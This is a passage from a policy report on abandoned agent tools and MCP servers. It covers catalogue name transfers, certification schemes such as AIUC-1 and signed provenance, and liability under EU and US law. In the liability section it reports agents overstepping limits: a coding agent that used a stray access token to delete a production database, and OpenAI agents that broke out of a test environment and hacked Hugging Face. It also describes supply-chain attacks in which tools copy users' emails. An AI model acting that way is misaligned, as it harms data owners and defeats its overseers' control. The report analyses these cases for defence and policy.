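Now suppose a catalogue freezes abandoned names but attaches a notice pointing to a reviewed fork. The engineer gets the same refusal, but the old entry now links to the fork. If a fifth of deployers act on the notice, 120 installations receive the repair.

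| | PEP 541 | npm's policy | Freeze with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the name | The engineer, from 12 April at the earliest | Still harbour-dev | Nobody |
| Installations repaired | 600 | Few | 120 |
| Installations exposed if the engineer is dishonest | 600 | Few | 120, less if reviewers catch the attack |
| If harbour-dev returns | Has to ask for the name back | Can publish at once | Can ask for the freeze to end |

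A fix and an attack reach the same users, so the number of installations does not determine which rule is better. If a hijacked installation does 50 times as much harm as one left with the old flaw, a transfer is worthwhile only when the chance that the applicant is dishonest is below 2%. Popular names need a stricter test because they attract more dishonest applicants, which supports WordPress's caution about large plugins.

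If hosts show the notice to deployers, freezing the name invoice-mcp is better, because each deployer can decide whether to trust the engineer. At present, agents install deprecated packages despite the warnings, so most of the 600 would keep a flaw that lets an invoice run commands. As long as that is the case, the operator should transfer the name, but only after a WordPress-style review of the whole program and its dependencies and a public waiting period. If there were no serious flaw to repair, the name should stay frozen, because there would be little reason to risk a transfer.

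## Certifying tools and publishers

A catalogue operator who reviews a tool before a transfer helps only the users of that catalogue. A certificate lets other people rely on the assessor's judgement without repeating the work. A certificate's value depends on what the assessor examined and whether it has changed since.

### What a certificate can attach to

| Attached to | Example | What it leaves uncovered |
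|---|---|---|
| One version | Signed proof of how someone built release 1.0.15 | Every later release, and flaws found afterwards |
| A publisher | A verified-publisher badge | What the publisher's tools do |
| A development process | The OpenSSF badge | The code in any particular release |
| A deployed agent | AIUC-1 | Who maintains the tools the agent calls |

Nearly all of these schemes begin with an application from the owner. An orphaned tool has nobody to apply, pay the auditor, answer questions or fix the problems the auditor finds. The author of an unclaimed listing could apply, but the operator who created the listing cannot describe how the author develops the tool. If a tool was certified before its maintainer left, users may keep relying on the certificate until it expires, and some certificates may never expire.

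### Badges in extension and editor stores

In 2022 Google added two free badges to the Chrome Web Store. Staff gave the "Featured" badge, which Google is now retiring, to extensions that followed its technical and design guidelines. The other badge goes to publishers with a verified identity and a record of following store policy.

Microsoft's Visual Studio Code marketplace shows a blue tick beside publishers who have proved control of a domain. Both the domain and one of the publisher's extensions must be at least six months old. The age rule stops throwaway accounts like those on Open VSX from getting the tick, but abandoned extensions can still meet it.

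In December 2025 Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, an extension with more than six million Chrome users, had been collecting people's conversations with AI chatbots since an update that July while keeping its Featured badge.

A verified badge can also mislead. In 2025, OX researchers built a malicious Visual Studio Code extension that still showed the verified symbol when installed from a file. Microsoft replied that its marketplace would have rejected the upload, which is a fair answer for people who install only from the marketplace.

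### OpenSSF's badge and Scorecard

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, runs two free schemes. One is the Best Practices badge, which has passing, silver and gold levels. A project's own team answers a questionnaire, and software checks some of the answers. Thousands of projects have started the questionnaire, but only a minority have finished it.

Several criteria deal directly with neglect. To pass, a project must be maintained and must have no flaw of medium or higher severity that has been public and unpatched for more than 60 days. The archived PostgreSQL server would fail both requirements. A silver project must also be able to accept changes and publish releases within a week of losing any one person. This criterion would do the most to prevent orphaned tools, but it relies on the team's own answers, which a maintainer who disappears will not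 correct.

Anyone can run OpenSSF's Scorecard program on a public repository without applying. It scores each of about 18 practices from 0 to 10, including code review and protection of the main branch. An archived repository scores zero for maintenance. Otherwise, the maintenance score depends on commits and replies to issues over the previous 90 days, so a small finished tool scores badly too. Scorecard also needs the repository's address, which is missing on npm for six of the official MCP packages.

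### Signed build provenance

Build provenance is a signed record of where a package came from. npm has supported it since 2023 and PyPI since 2024. It is free and works as follows:

1. A hosted service, such as GitHub's automation service, builds the package from a public repository.
2. The service vouches for the identity of the repository and the build instructions.
3. Sigstore, a free signing project, issues a certificate that is valid for a few minutes.
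4. The build process uses it to sign a statement containing the package's fingerprint, the repository and the exact commit.
5. The signature goes into a public log, where anyone can check it against the package.

A valid signature shows that the package came from that commit. A similar rule in the Chrome Web Store would have exposed the October release of The Great Suspender, which did not match the public code. It would also have helped with XZ Utils, where the attacker put part of the backdoor's build script in the release files but not in the repository.

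Provenance does not show that the code is safe. The developer of postmark-mcp could have committed the email-copying line to a public repository and still obtained a valid signature. The provenance record stays valid after the maintainer leaves, so a deployer who wants to adopt a fork can use it to identify the commit to start from.

### Microsoft's attestation and certification

Microsoft offers publishers of apps for Microsoft 365 two levels of assurance. Under publisher attestation, the publisher answers questions about security and data handling, and Microsoft publishes the answers without an audit. For Microsoft 365 Certification, assessors examine evidence, including the results of an attempt to break into the app. The certification lasts a year, so a publisher who stops replying eventually loses it.

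Microsoft has a separate certification process for connectors, which link its automation products to outside services. Independent publishers can submit connectors for services they do not own, so a certified connector may have no support from the company that runs the service. If the connector's volunteer author leaves, that company has no duty to take over.

### AIUC-1 for AI agents

AIUC-1 is the most thorough scheme that covers agents' use of tools. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 to certify individual agents. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board (an international group of financial authorities), includes the standard's 51 requirements.

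*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes AIUC-1 certification from the viewpoint of Schellman, the first accredited auditor. The applicant chooses which agent to certify. AIUC's team looks for gaps and helps the applicant close them, then tests the agent against attacks. An auditor examines the remaining evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate. Most organisations finish in four to eight weeks.

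An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months but lapses unless testers examine the agent at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which holds one. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 tests on its own agent and names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other certificate holders. Auditors now include BSI, which offers the audit of operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm accredited in November.

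The standard deals with tools mainly by controlling the agent. Applicants are expected to restrict its calls to approved functions and MCP servers, and outside testers try to provoke unauthorised calls every quarter. None of the 51 requirements is about who maintains a tool, and the requirement on checking suppliers covers AI model providers. Applicants "may" watch an MCP server's tool definitions for changes after approval, but they don't have to. A certified agent could therefore call an orphaned server all year if the server was on the approved list.

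AIUC's advice to the financial authorities is stricter, recommending that an agent be reassessed after changes to its tools, connected systems or supply chain. AIUC's own standard requires formal approval for changes to the model, the main prompt, the guardrails and the user's workflow. It leaves other material changes to the applicant's judgement, and a change in an approved tool's owner is easy to overlook.

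Quarterly testing is also too infrequent to reliably catch attacks as short as those described earlier. If testers picked a random day in each 91-day quarter, they would have had about a 9% chance of testing during the eight days when postmark-mcp was leaking emails, and a 24% chance of testing while the Paperclip skills were malicious. Even during those eight days, a test of the agent's calls would probably have missed the theft, because it happened inside postmark-mcp.

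In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in MCP security generally. They sorted attacks by which party could stop them first and compared the result with existing defences. Most defences focus on the tools, while registries and the supply chain remain among the least protected areas.

### The MCP foundation, the Cloud Security Alliance and NIST

The first official MCP certification is for people. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Introducing the MCPA* describes a two-hour multiple-choice exam on how the protocol works, including permissions and trust. The credential lasts two years and shows employers that a developer understands MCP, but it does not assess any server the developer has published.

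The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, runs the STAR Registry, a public list of companies' security controls. Since June 2026, listed companies that also hold AIUC-1 certification have been able to display its mark there, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). This makes certificates easier to find, but a buyer can mistake the mark for approval of everything the company makes. The certificate covers one product, as the Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) explains.

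NIST, the US standards agency, has an initiative on standards for AI agents. Its main guidance on AI risk has no direct certification path, as Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, so a deployer can follow the guidance but cannot ask a tool's publisher for a NIST certificate.

### Attestations under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may offer a way to certify tools whose owners are gone. Manufacturers have to check the open-source components they build into products, and Article 25 allows the European Commission to set up voluntary programmes that make this easier. According to the European Union's *Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024), the software's developers, its users or other third parties may assess it.

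That wording could let several companies that depend on an abandoned server share the cost of one assessment, without the missing maintainer's help. They would still need someone to fix any problems the assessor found, so the assessment would be most useful as a starting point for a fork.

The attestation programmes do not exist yet. Slides from FOSDEM, a yearly open-source conference, list a study on them as still to come. The Eclipse Foundation's *Cyber Resilience Attestations* is a project to draft recommendations on their contents and procedures. In *ORC's Joint Statement*, Giacomoni (2026) says a group of open-source organisations wants voluntary attestations at several levels, with a free basic one, and a way for manufacturers to pay the projects they rely on.

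Some open-source developers worry that a voluntary scheme will become compulsory in practice. Neag warns in *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance* that some self-attestation models could upset the balance that Article 25 was meant to strike. OpenSSF wants projects to carry no legal obligation or expectation of certification. The worry is reasonable, because a volunteer who receives the same questionnaire from 40 manufacturers may stop maintaining the tool and leave it orphaned.

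### Whether certificates track safety

The few studies that compare certified with uncertified products have discouraging results, and none covers agent tools. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman compared websites with and without privacy seals. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known provider, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. A competing seal with stricter requirements did somewhat better, so the study is stronger evidence against lax certification than against certification in general.

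Nusrat Zahan and colleagues tested whether Scorecard results predicted the number of reported vulnerabilities in npm and PyPI packages. Their models explained only 9% to 12% of the variation. Packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities, probably in part because researchers examine popular, well-run projects more closely.

The evidence for AIUC-1 is even thinner. One of the standard's examples of good practice is that a coding agent should avoid known-abandoned packages in the code it writes. Cursor held a certificate by late August 2026, and in November Glow named Cursor among the hosts where agents had installed deprecated MCP servers. This doesn't prove that the certificate failed, because Glow's sessions may predate it, the certificate may not cover all of Cursor, and installing a server is different from writing code. But a buyer could easily have assumed that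 the certificate covered installing deprecated servers.

The design of AIUC-1 also gives reason for caution. Zeltser notes that the applicant chooses both the agent and the auditor, while AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the related insurance. He compares this with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC also accredits its own auditors. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a joint certification with the American accountants' professional body, which may bring more outside involvement. That body has difficulties with the related SOC 2 security audits, and the Journal of Accountancy has published warnings that promises of "fast and easy" audits threaten their credibility.

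### The case that certificates deter neglect

One good argument for certification is that renewal makes neglect visible. A maintainer can leave a package on npm for years without doing anything, but the holder of a yearly certificate has to renew it. This works only if the certificate expires and the catalogue shows that it has lapsed. A permanent badge hides neglect because it doesn't change when the maintainer leaves.

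The second reply is that certification can give an injured customer someone to pursue. Stan (2026) explains in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that insurers at Lloyd's of London cover a certified agent's customers if it fails in a way that AIUC-1 should have ruled out. Those customers can be paid without proving which of several companies was at fault. AIUC's founders add that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC, which gives it an incentive to test properly. The strength of that incentive depends on how AIUC and other insurers split each loss.

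This helps with orphaned tools only indirectly. The insurance belongs to the agent's customers, and nobody insures the abandoned server. But an agent's maker who could lose a certificate or pay a higher premium has a reason to ask who maintains each tool on the approved list. AIUC could require this check by extending its supplier checks from model providers to tool developers. Agent makers would then have to replace or adopt some orphaned tools, and would have a record of who approved the rest.

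AIUC warns that certification neither guarantees safety nor relieves a financial institution of accountability. A deployer that stops its own checks once it sees a certificate is less protected than one that never saw the certificate and kept checking.

### A certified server, sold and updated twice

Suppose harbour-dev is a small company and its invoice-mcp has every mark available to it: a verified domain, a passing OpenSSF badge, signed provenance on every release, and a Microsoft certification for the app built around it. A bookkeeping agent with an AIUC-1 certificate has invoice-mcp on its approved list.

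On 1 March the company sells the server, domain, repository and accounts. On 1 April the buyer releases version 2.0, which drops the automated tests that the OpenSSF badge requires. On 1 May the buyer releases version 2.1, which sends a copy of every invoice to the buyer's machine. The Microsoft row below assumes that nobody reports the changes before the yearly review.

| Scheme | After the sale | After version 2.0 | After version 2.1 | Who must notice |
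|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified domain | Stands | Stands | Stands until someone reports the theft | Users and researchers |
| OpenSSF badge | Stands | Undeserved, but still on display | Undeserved, but still on display | The buyer, who would have to correct the answers |
| Scorecard | Unchanged | May rise, because new commits count as maintenance | May rise further | Whoever reads the new code |
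| Provenance | Old releases keep theirs | Valid for the new release | Valid for the new release | Whoever reads the code at the named commit |
| Microsoft certification | Stands | Stands | Stands | The buyer, then the assessors at the yearly review |
| AIUC-1 on the agent | Stands | Stands | Stands | The agent's maker |

No mark disappears automatically, and the buyer is the person best placed to report most of the changes. Continuous scanning works a little better. Glama repeats its whole analysis after every commit and records changes in maintainers, so a deployer who read the server's page in March could have learned of the sale. Glama might still miss the theft, because one of its tests looks for traffic to addresses that do not appear in the server's code, and the buyer has put the address in the code.

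The agent's maker has the best chance of stopping version 2.1 of invoice-mcp. If the maker has pinned the server and all its dependencies, someone has to approve 2.1 before any invoice leaves. If invoice-mcp runs remotely, the maker can't pin it and has to find out about the sale some other way.

Catalogue operators could make the marks more reliable by tying each one to a publisher, a version and a date. When the account or domain changes hands, the operator would suspend the marks until the new owner qualifies. After an unreviewed update, it would show which version the assessor examined. Honest buyers would lose the marks for a few weeks. The operator would still miss sales that leave the account in place, as every ownership check does. But it could require anyone who displays a mark to report a sale. If the company had reported its sale, invoice-mcp would have lost its marks on 1 March,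 two months before the first invoice was copied.

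## Who is liable under current law

Suppose a furniture retailer in Hamburg wants its agent to email delivery notices to customers. The agent runs in a paid host application, and the staff let it install whatever it needs. On 11 January 2027, it finds an email server called mail-mcp in an index and installs it. The index's operator scraped the entry in 2025, and nobody ever claimed it. The author, harbour-dev, wrote the server as a hobby and deleted their GitHub account in the summer of 2026. A stranger then registered the account's name and uploaded a new program at the old address, which delivers every email correctly but also sends the stranger a copy.

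When the retailer finds out three weeks later, the stranger already has the messages of 2,000 customers. One customer has paid €3,000 on a forged invoice that quoted her real order. The program has also deleted the family photos on an employee's own laptop, and the retailer has paid investigators €40,000.

Courts do not yet appear to have decided any case about a harmful agent tool or skill, so the rules on liability have to come from statutes and from rulings on apps, online shops and chatbots.

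### What the retailer owes its customers

The customers' best claim is against the retailer, although it never saw the program's code. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the retailer is the "controller" of its customers' data because it decides how and why to use them, and it must protect them with appropriate security. Article 82 entitles anyone harmed by a breach of the Regulation to compensation, even if the harm is not financial. The retailer avoids liability only if it proves that it bears no responsibility for the event that caused the harm.

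The EU's Court of Justice applied these rules in December 2023 to a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency. The judges held that a successful break-in does not prove poor security, but that the controller must show its security was good enough. They also accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as harm. The retailer would struggle to defend its security, since it allowed an agent to connect an unreviewed program to its customers' email.

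In November 2024, in a case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data is harm in itself and suggested about €100 as compensation. At that rate the retailer would owe €200,000 if all 2,000 customers claimed, though few people sue over €100. The customer with the forged invoice can also claim her €3,000 if she shows that the forger used the leaked message.

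The retailer also has to report the leak to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to customers is high, the retailer must warn them directly.

### When software becomes a product

Under product liability law, a manufacturer must pay for the harm its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer took all reasonable care. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this rule to software, whether people install it or use it over a network. The 1985 directive it replaces did not mention software, so lawyers argued over whether software was covered.

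Information is still not a product, and the Directive's recitals (its explanatory introduction) give e-books and "mere source code" as examples of information. A court could treat a skill as either information or a product. A skill may be a page of plain-language instructions, which looks like information, but an agent acts on it much as a computer runs a program.

The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* and Drug & Device Law Blog (2026) both report that this was corrected. The European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, still gives the old date.

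Member states have until 9 December to put the Directive into national law, and some will be late. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Germany's parliament passed its version on 8 October 2026, and the government published it on 27 October. As of 4 December, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A directive does not bind private companies until a state turns it into national law, so an Austrian victim would have to sue under the old Austrian act. The court would read that act in line with the Directive as far as the act's wording allowed.

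It is less clear how the date applies to software that people already use, such as the retailer's host application, which first went on sale in 2025. For physical goods, the date of each item counts, so a new car comes under the new rules even if the model is old. It is uncertain whether each new download counts in the same way. An update brings a program under the new rules if it modifies the program substantially, for instance by giving it a new purpose that creates a new danger.

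### Which losses count

Only people can claim under the Directive, and only for three kinds of damage: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work; and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work. The recitals distinguish destroying data from leaking them, and state that privacy infringements and purely economic losses do not trigger liability by themselves.

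In the Hamburg case, this leaves only the employee's photos, and only if the employee has no free way of getting them back, such as a backup. The 2,000 customers cannot claim for the leak, the customer who paid the forged invoice cannot claim her €3,000, and the retailer cannot claim its €40,000.

Most of the attacks on agent tools described earlier were thefts of messages, passwords and keys, so the Directive would have done little for their victims. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, could not have claimed under it either, because it is a company and the data it lost were for business. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how PocketOS lost its production database in April, when a coding agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume.

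### Who must pay for the photos

*Harbour-dev* almost certainly owes the employee nothing. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to an open repository does not count as putting it on the market, and non-profit organisations usually keep the exemption too. A developer loses the exemption by charging for the software, or by asking for users' personal data for any purpose beyond improving its security or compatibility. A company that gives a program away on its own website may also lose it. Januschewsky, who runs a small business, suspects that the commercial setting matters more than whether the software is free. The Directive's definitions support this, since they cover commercial supply "free of charge".

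If harbour-dev had sold the server, it would remain liable for defects that appeared after the sale, including those caused by missing security updates, only as long as it could still supply updates. It lost that ability when it deleted the account. Read literally, the rule treats a seller who abandons a product completely better than one who keeps the account and neglects it. A court might refuse to let sellers escape liability by giving up their own access, and the seller would still be liable for defects that existed at the time of sale.

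*The stranger* is liable for everything, including the €3,000, because ordinary law makes people pay for harm they cause on purpose, but the stranger may be hard to find. Under the Directive, a victim has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The three years therefore don't start while the publisher can't be identified, but the right to sue generally ends after ten years. Some publishers are easy to find, such as the developer behind postmark-mcp, who used a real name. If the new publisher were an honest volunteer who had adopted the name and made a mistake, the open-source exemption would apply again.

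*The host application's maker* is the most promising defendant, since it sells its product commercially. The employee could argue that mail-mcp became a component of the host, because a manufacturer is liable for components that others connect to its product with its consent. Under the recitals, however, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid others. A maker whose users add servers from a menu could rely on this. Here, the maker's own software chose and installed the server, which goes further than making a connection possible, but no court has yet decided where consent begins.

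The better argument seems to be that the host itself was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people connect to it. Under the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm. The employee could say that people expect an agent to check whether an account has changed hands before installing that account's program. The maker would answer that catalogues don't supply this information and that no rival checks for it.

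The procedure favours the employee. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to hand over evidence, such as the agent's logs, and must presume a defect if the maker doesn't. The court must also presume a defect that is likely but excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons. The maker cannot exclude its liability in its terms of use, and the stranger's crime does not reduce what the maker owes. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier, so victims whose losses fall outside the Directive don't get this help.

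*The retailer* does not become a manufacturer by using a tool internally, in Januschewsky's view. It does become one if it sells the agent to other shops with mail-mcp built in. A manufacturer that builds a hobbyist's free software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, while the hobbyist stays exempt. The seller of an agent that contains an orphaned server is therefore the only one liable for defects in the server. If the component comes from a small software company, an injured person can claim the full amount from either firm, though the two may agree in advance that the seller will not recover what it pays from the small company.

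### What the catalogue's operator owes

An online platform can be liable under the Directive only if it meets three conditions: it lets consumers conclude contracts with traders, it presents the product so that an average consumer would think the platform or someone under its control supplies it, and it does not name a manufacturer, importer or similar business in the EU within a month of an injured person's request. The index in the Hamburg case does not meet the first condition because it only links to free code.

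A distributor, meaning a company that supplies the product itself in the course of business, has less protection. It is liable as if it were the manufacturer when it cannot name, within a month, either a responsible business in the EU or its own supplier. A paid marketplace that delivers copies of tools might count as a distributor, which would give it good reason to know whose tools it offers. It is uncertain whether the marketplace could rely on the open-source exemption when the tool began as somebody's hobby.

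Outside product liability, operators rely on the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act. A host is not liable for information it stores at a user's request if it does not know the information is illegal and acts quickly once it does. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality obvious. A sufficiently clear report from a user counts as knowledge. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor, and Article 7 lets a host scan voluntarily without losing the exemption. GitHub, which stored the stranger's program at the stranger's request, would keep the exemption as long as it acted quickly after the retailer reported it.

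The index's position is weaker than GitHub's. No user asked the index's operator to store the entry for mail-mcp, so the wording of Article 6 does not seem to fit a scraped listing. Operators who promote particular tools also risk losing the exemption. The Court of Justice ruled in L'Oréal v eBay (2011) that it does not cover a platform that plays an active role in presenting or promoting offers. The exemption also does not protect a marketplace from liability under consumer law if the marketplace appears to be the seller.

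Even without the exemption, the operator would be liable only if the customers could show that it broke a duty it owed them under national law. German law generally does not compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness, and it would be hard to show that the operator of a free index owed a duty to the customers of a shop it had never heard of. The customers would have a better case if the operator had ignored a warning about mail-mcp.

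### Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security duties for companies that sell software and devices there, and authorities enforce it with fines. Some provisions already apply, but the main duties begin on 11 December 2027. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* notes that the Act defines software very broadly, as computer code in an electronic information system.

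Starting in December 2027, manufacturers must check the open-source components they build into their products, including non-commercial ones. If a manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, it must report the flaw to whoever maintains the component and repair its own product. If it writes a fix, it must share the code. When a component is orphaned, nobody receives the report, but the manufacturer must still repair its product. A company that sells an agent containing the archived Puppeteer server could no longer respond that the code is out of scope, as the server's former maintainers did.

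The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or of a severe security incident, must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, or within a month for a severe incident. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The reporting duty covers products already on sale, so it would apply to the retailer's host application in January 2027.

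The Act might still produce no report about mail-mcp. The host's maker has to report if the attacker exploited a weakness in the host, but it could argue that its program worked as designed. Harbour-dev is not a manufacturer under the Act because the server was a hobby project, and the retailer is only a user. The GDPR report would then be the only compulsory one. It goes to a data protection authority, whose main concern is the retailer's customers, not other companies running the same server.

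The Act gives lighter duties to "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that provide sustained support for free software intended for commercial use. Prighter's *Obligations of economic operators* reproduces Article 24, under which a steward must write and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages developers to handle vulnerabilities well and report them voluntarily. Stewards must also cooperate with the authorities, but cannot be fined. A foundation that supports the official MCP software could be a steward, but an individual such as Harbour-dev could not. An orphaned tool almost by definition has no steward.

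The Act does not entitle victims to compensation, but it can help them in court. If a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court must presume that it was defective, which would help the employee with the photos. German law also lets people sue over the breach of a statute that exists to protect them, and they can recover financial losses this way. Courts have not yet decided whether the Act is such a statute.

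### Licences, negligence and defective software in the United States

If the retailer were in California, the software's licence would probably defeat its claim against harbour-dev. Most free software carries a licence such as MIT's, which provides the program "as is" and excludes the author's liability. The licence is an agreement between harbour-dev and whoever uses the server. The customers never accepted it, but they would have to show that harbour-dev owed them a duty of care and broke it by closing an account. American courts do not appear to have held a volunteer liable on such a ground.

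Victims of the stranger can sue under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if their losses reach $5,000. The same provision bars claims for negligent software design, so victims cannot use it to sue the author or the host's maker.

Negligence claims against the retailer depend on the state. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2018 that the hospital group UPMC had a duty to protect its employees' data with reasonable care, and that the employees could claim purely financial losses. Courts in some other states have found no such duty. The U.S. Supreme Court also ruled in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that the risk of future harm is not enough for a damages claim in federal court. The customer who paid the forged invoice would meet this standard, but most of the other 1,999 might not.

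California's privacy law avoids the problem by fixing damages at $107 to $799 per person per breach, or $214,000 to about $1.6 million for 2,000 customers. But the law covers only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $27 million. It also covers only sensitive combinations of data, such as a name with a Social Security number or an email address with its password. An ordinary delivery notice contains neither, so most of these customers would get nothing.

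American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI proceed. Florida's attorney general has made a similar argument against OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Even where software counts as a product, strict liability generally covers injury and property damage, not purely financial loss. A leaked mailbox therefore falls outside the American rule for much the same reason it falls outside the Directive.

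### App stores, Amazon and Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the broader American counterpart of the hosting exemption. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Unlike a European host, the service generally keeps this protection even after it learns about the harmful content.

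*Diep v. Apple* applied the rule to an app store. Hadona Diep downloaded Toast Plus, a fake cryptocurrency wallet, from Apple's App Store, and thieves took her coins. She and another user sued Apple, which had reviewed and approved the app. A federal court dismissed the case in 2022. In March 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that Section 230 blocked the claims over Apple's distribution of the app. It did not block the claims over Apple's own statements that its store was safe, but the judges found those claims too vague.

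An American index that copied harbour-dev's description would probably not be liable under this reasoning. An operator who labelled mail-mcp "safe to use" would be more exposed, because the label is the operator's own statement. A summary written by the operator's AI model may also expose the operator. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries because they express Google's own business activities, and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. Schneier makes the same distinction between passing on other people's words and producing new ones.

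Courts have been harsher on Amazon in cases about physical goods whose sellers had disappeared or could not be brought to court. In *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019), a dog collar broke, and the leash recoiled and blinded the dog's owner in one eye. Neither she nor Amazon could find the seller. A federal appeals panel held that Amazon was itself a seller under Pennsylvania law, but the full court set the ruling aside for a rehearing, and the parties settled in 2020. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), where a laptop battery exploded, a California appeals court reached the same result as the panel. It reasoned that Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the package. It also held that Section 230 did not apply because the claim concerned Amazon's part in the sale.

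Other courts disagree. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Texas ruled that Amazon was not a seller of goods it never owned, even though the third-party seller in that case could not be traced. The case involved a child who had swallowed a battery from a remote control.

In July 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided that Amazon was legally a "distributor" of goods it stores and ships for other sellers. The decision covered more than 400,000 items, including carbon monoxide detectors that did not sound an alarm. In January 2025 the Commission ordered Amazon to notify buyers and pay refunds, and in March Amazon asked a federal court to overturn the order.

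These rulings depend on the company's role in the sale. An index that stores nothing and takes no money is very unlike Amazon, while a marketplace that bills customers for tools and runs the servers itself is much closer. But *Oberdorf* and *Bolger* concerned injured people. A marketplace that lost a *Bolger*-style case might have to pay when a faulty tool overheats someone's boiler, yet owe nothing for stolen emails.

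### Blaming the agent

The retailer might argue that it isn't liable because its agent chose mail-mcp. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, which had called its chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as legal agents of whoever deploys them, just as a company is bound by contracts its employees sign. Frankfurt Kurnit's lawyers expect American courts to ask whether the company authorised the agent's conduct. That would be easy to show here, because the retailer let its agent install whatever it needed.

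Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to both the host's maker and the retailer. They may still dispute what caused the harm or whether they could have foreseen it, and they may argue that others, including the stranger, were at fault.

In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, took a similar position, saying that businesses cannot give up responsibility when their agents do something wrong (PYMNTS, *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions*, 2026). As a commissioner in 2024, he had opposed an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews, arguing that punishing the developer of a general-purpose tool for what others might do with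 it stretched the agency's powers (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). The two positions are compatible because the first concerns companies that use agents and the second companies that make tools. Together they suggest that the FTC would pursue the retailer before the host's maker.

Ferguson's remarks are not a rule, and customers cannot sue under the FTC Act. The agency can act against a company whose security is unreasonably poor, but a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the agency to win money for victims. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that the FTC began an inquiry in October into leading AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The inquiry has not led to a published finding.

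Two lawsuits against OpenAI will test how far a company is liable for what its agents do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued in San Francisco on 29 September under California's computer crime law. The nonprofit relies on the new statute to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, and it wants the court to prevent further hacking, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California filed its own suit in November, and OpenAI complained that it "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Neither suit appears to have led to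 a ruling.

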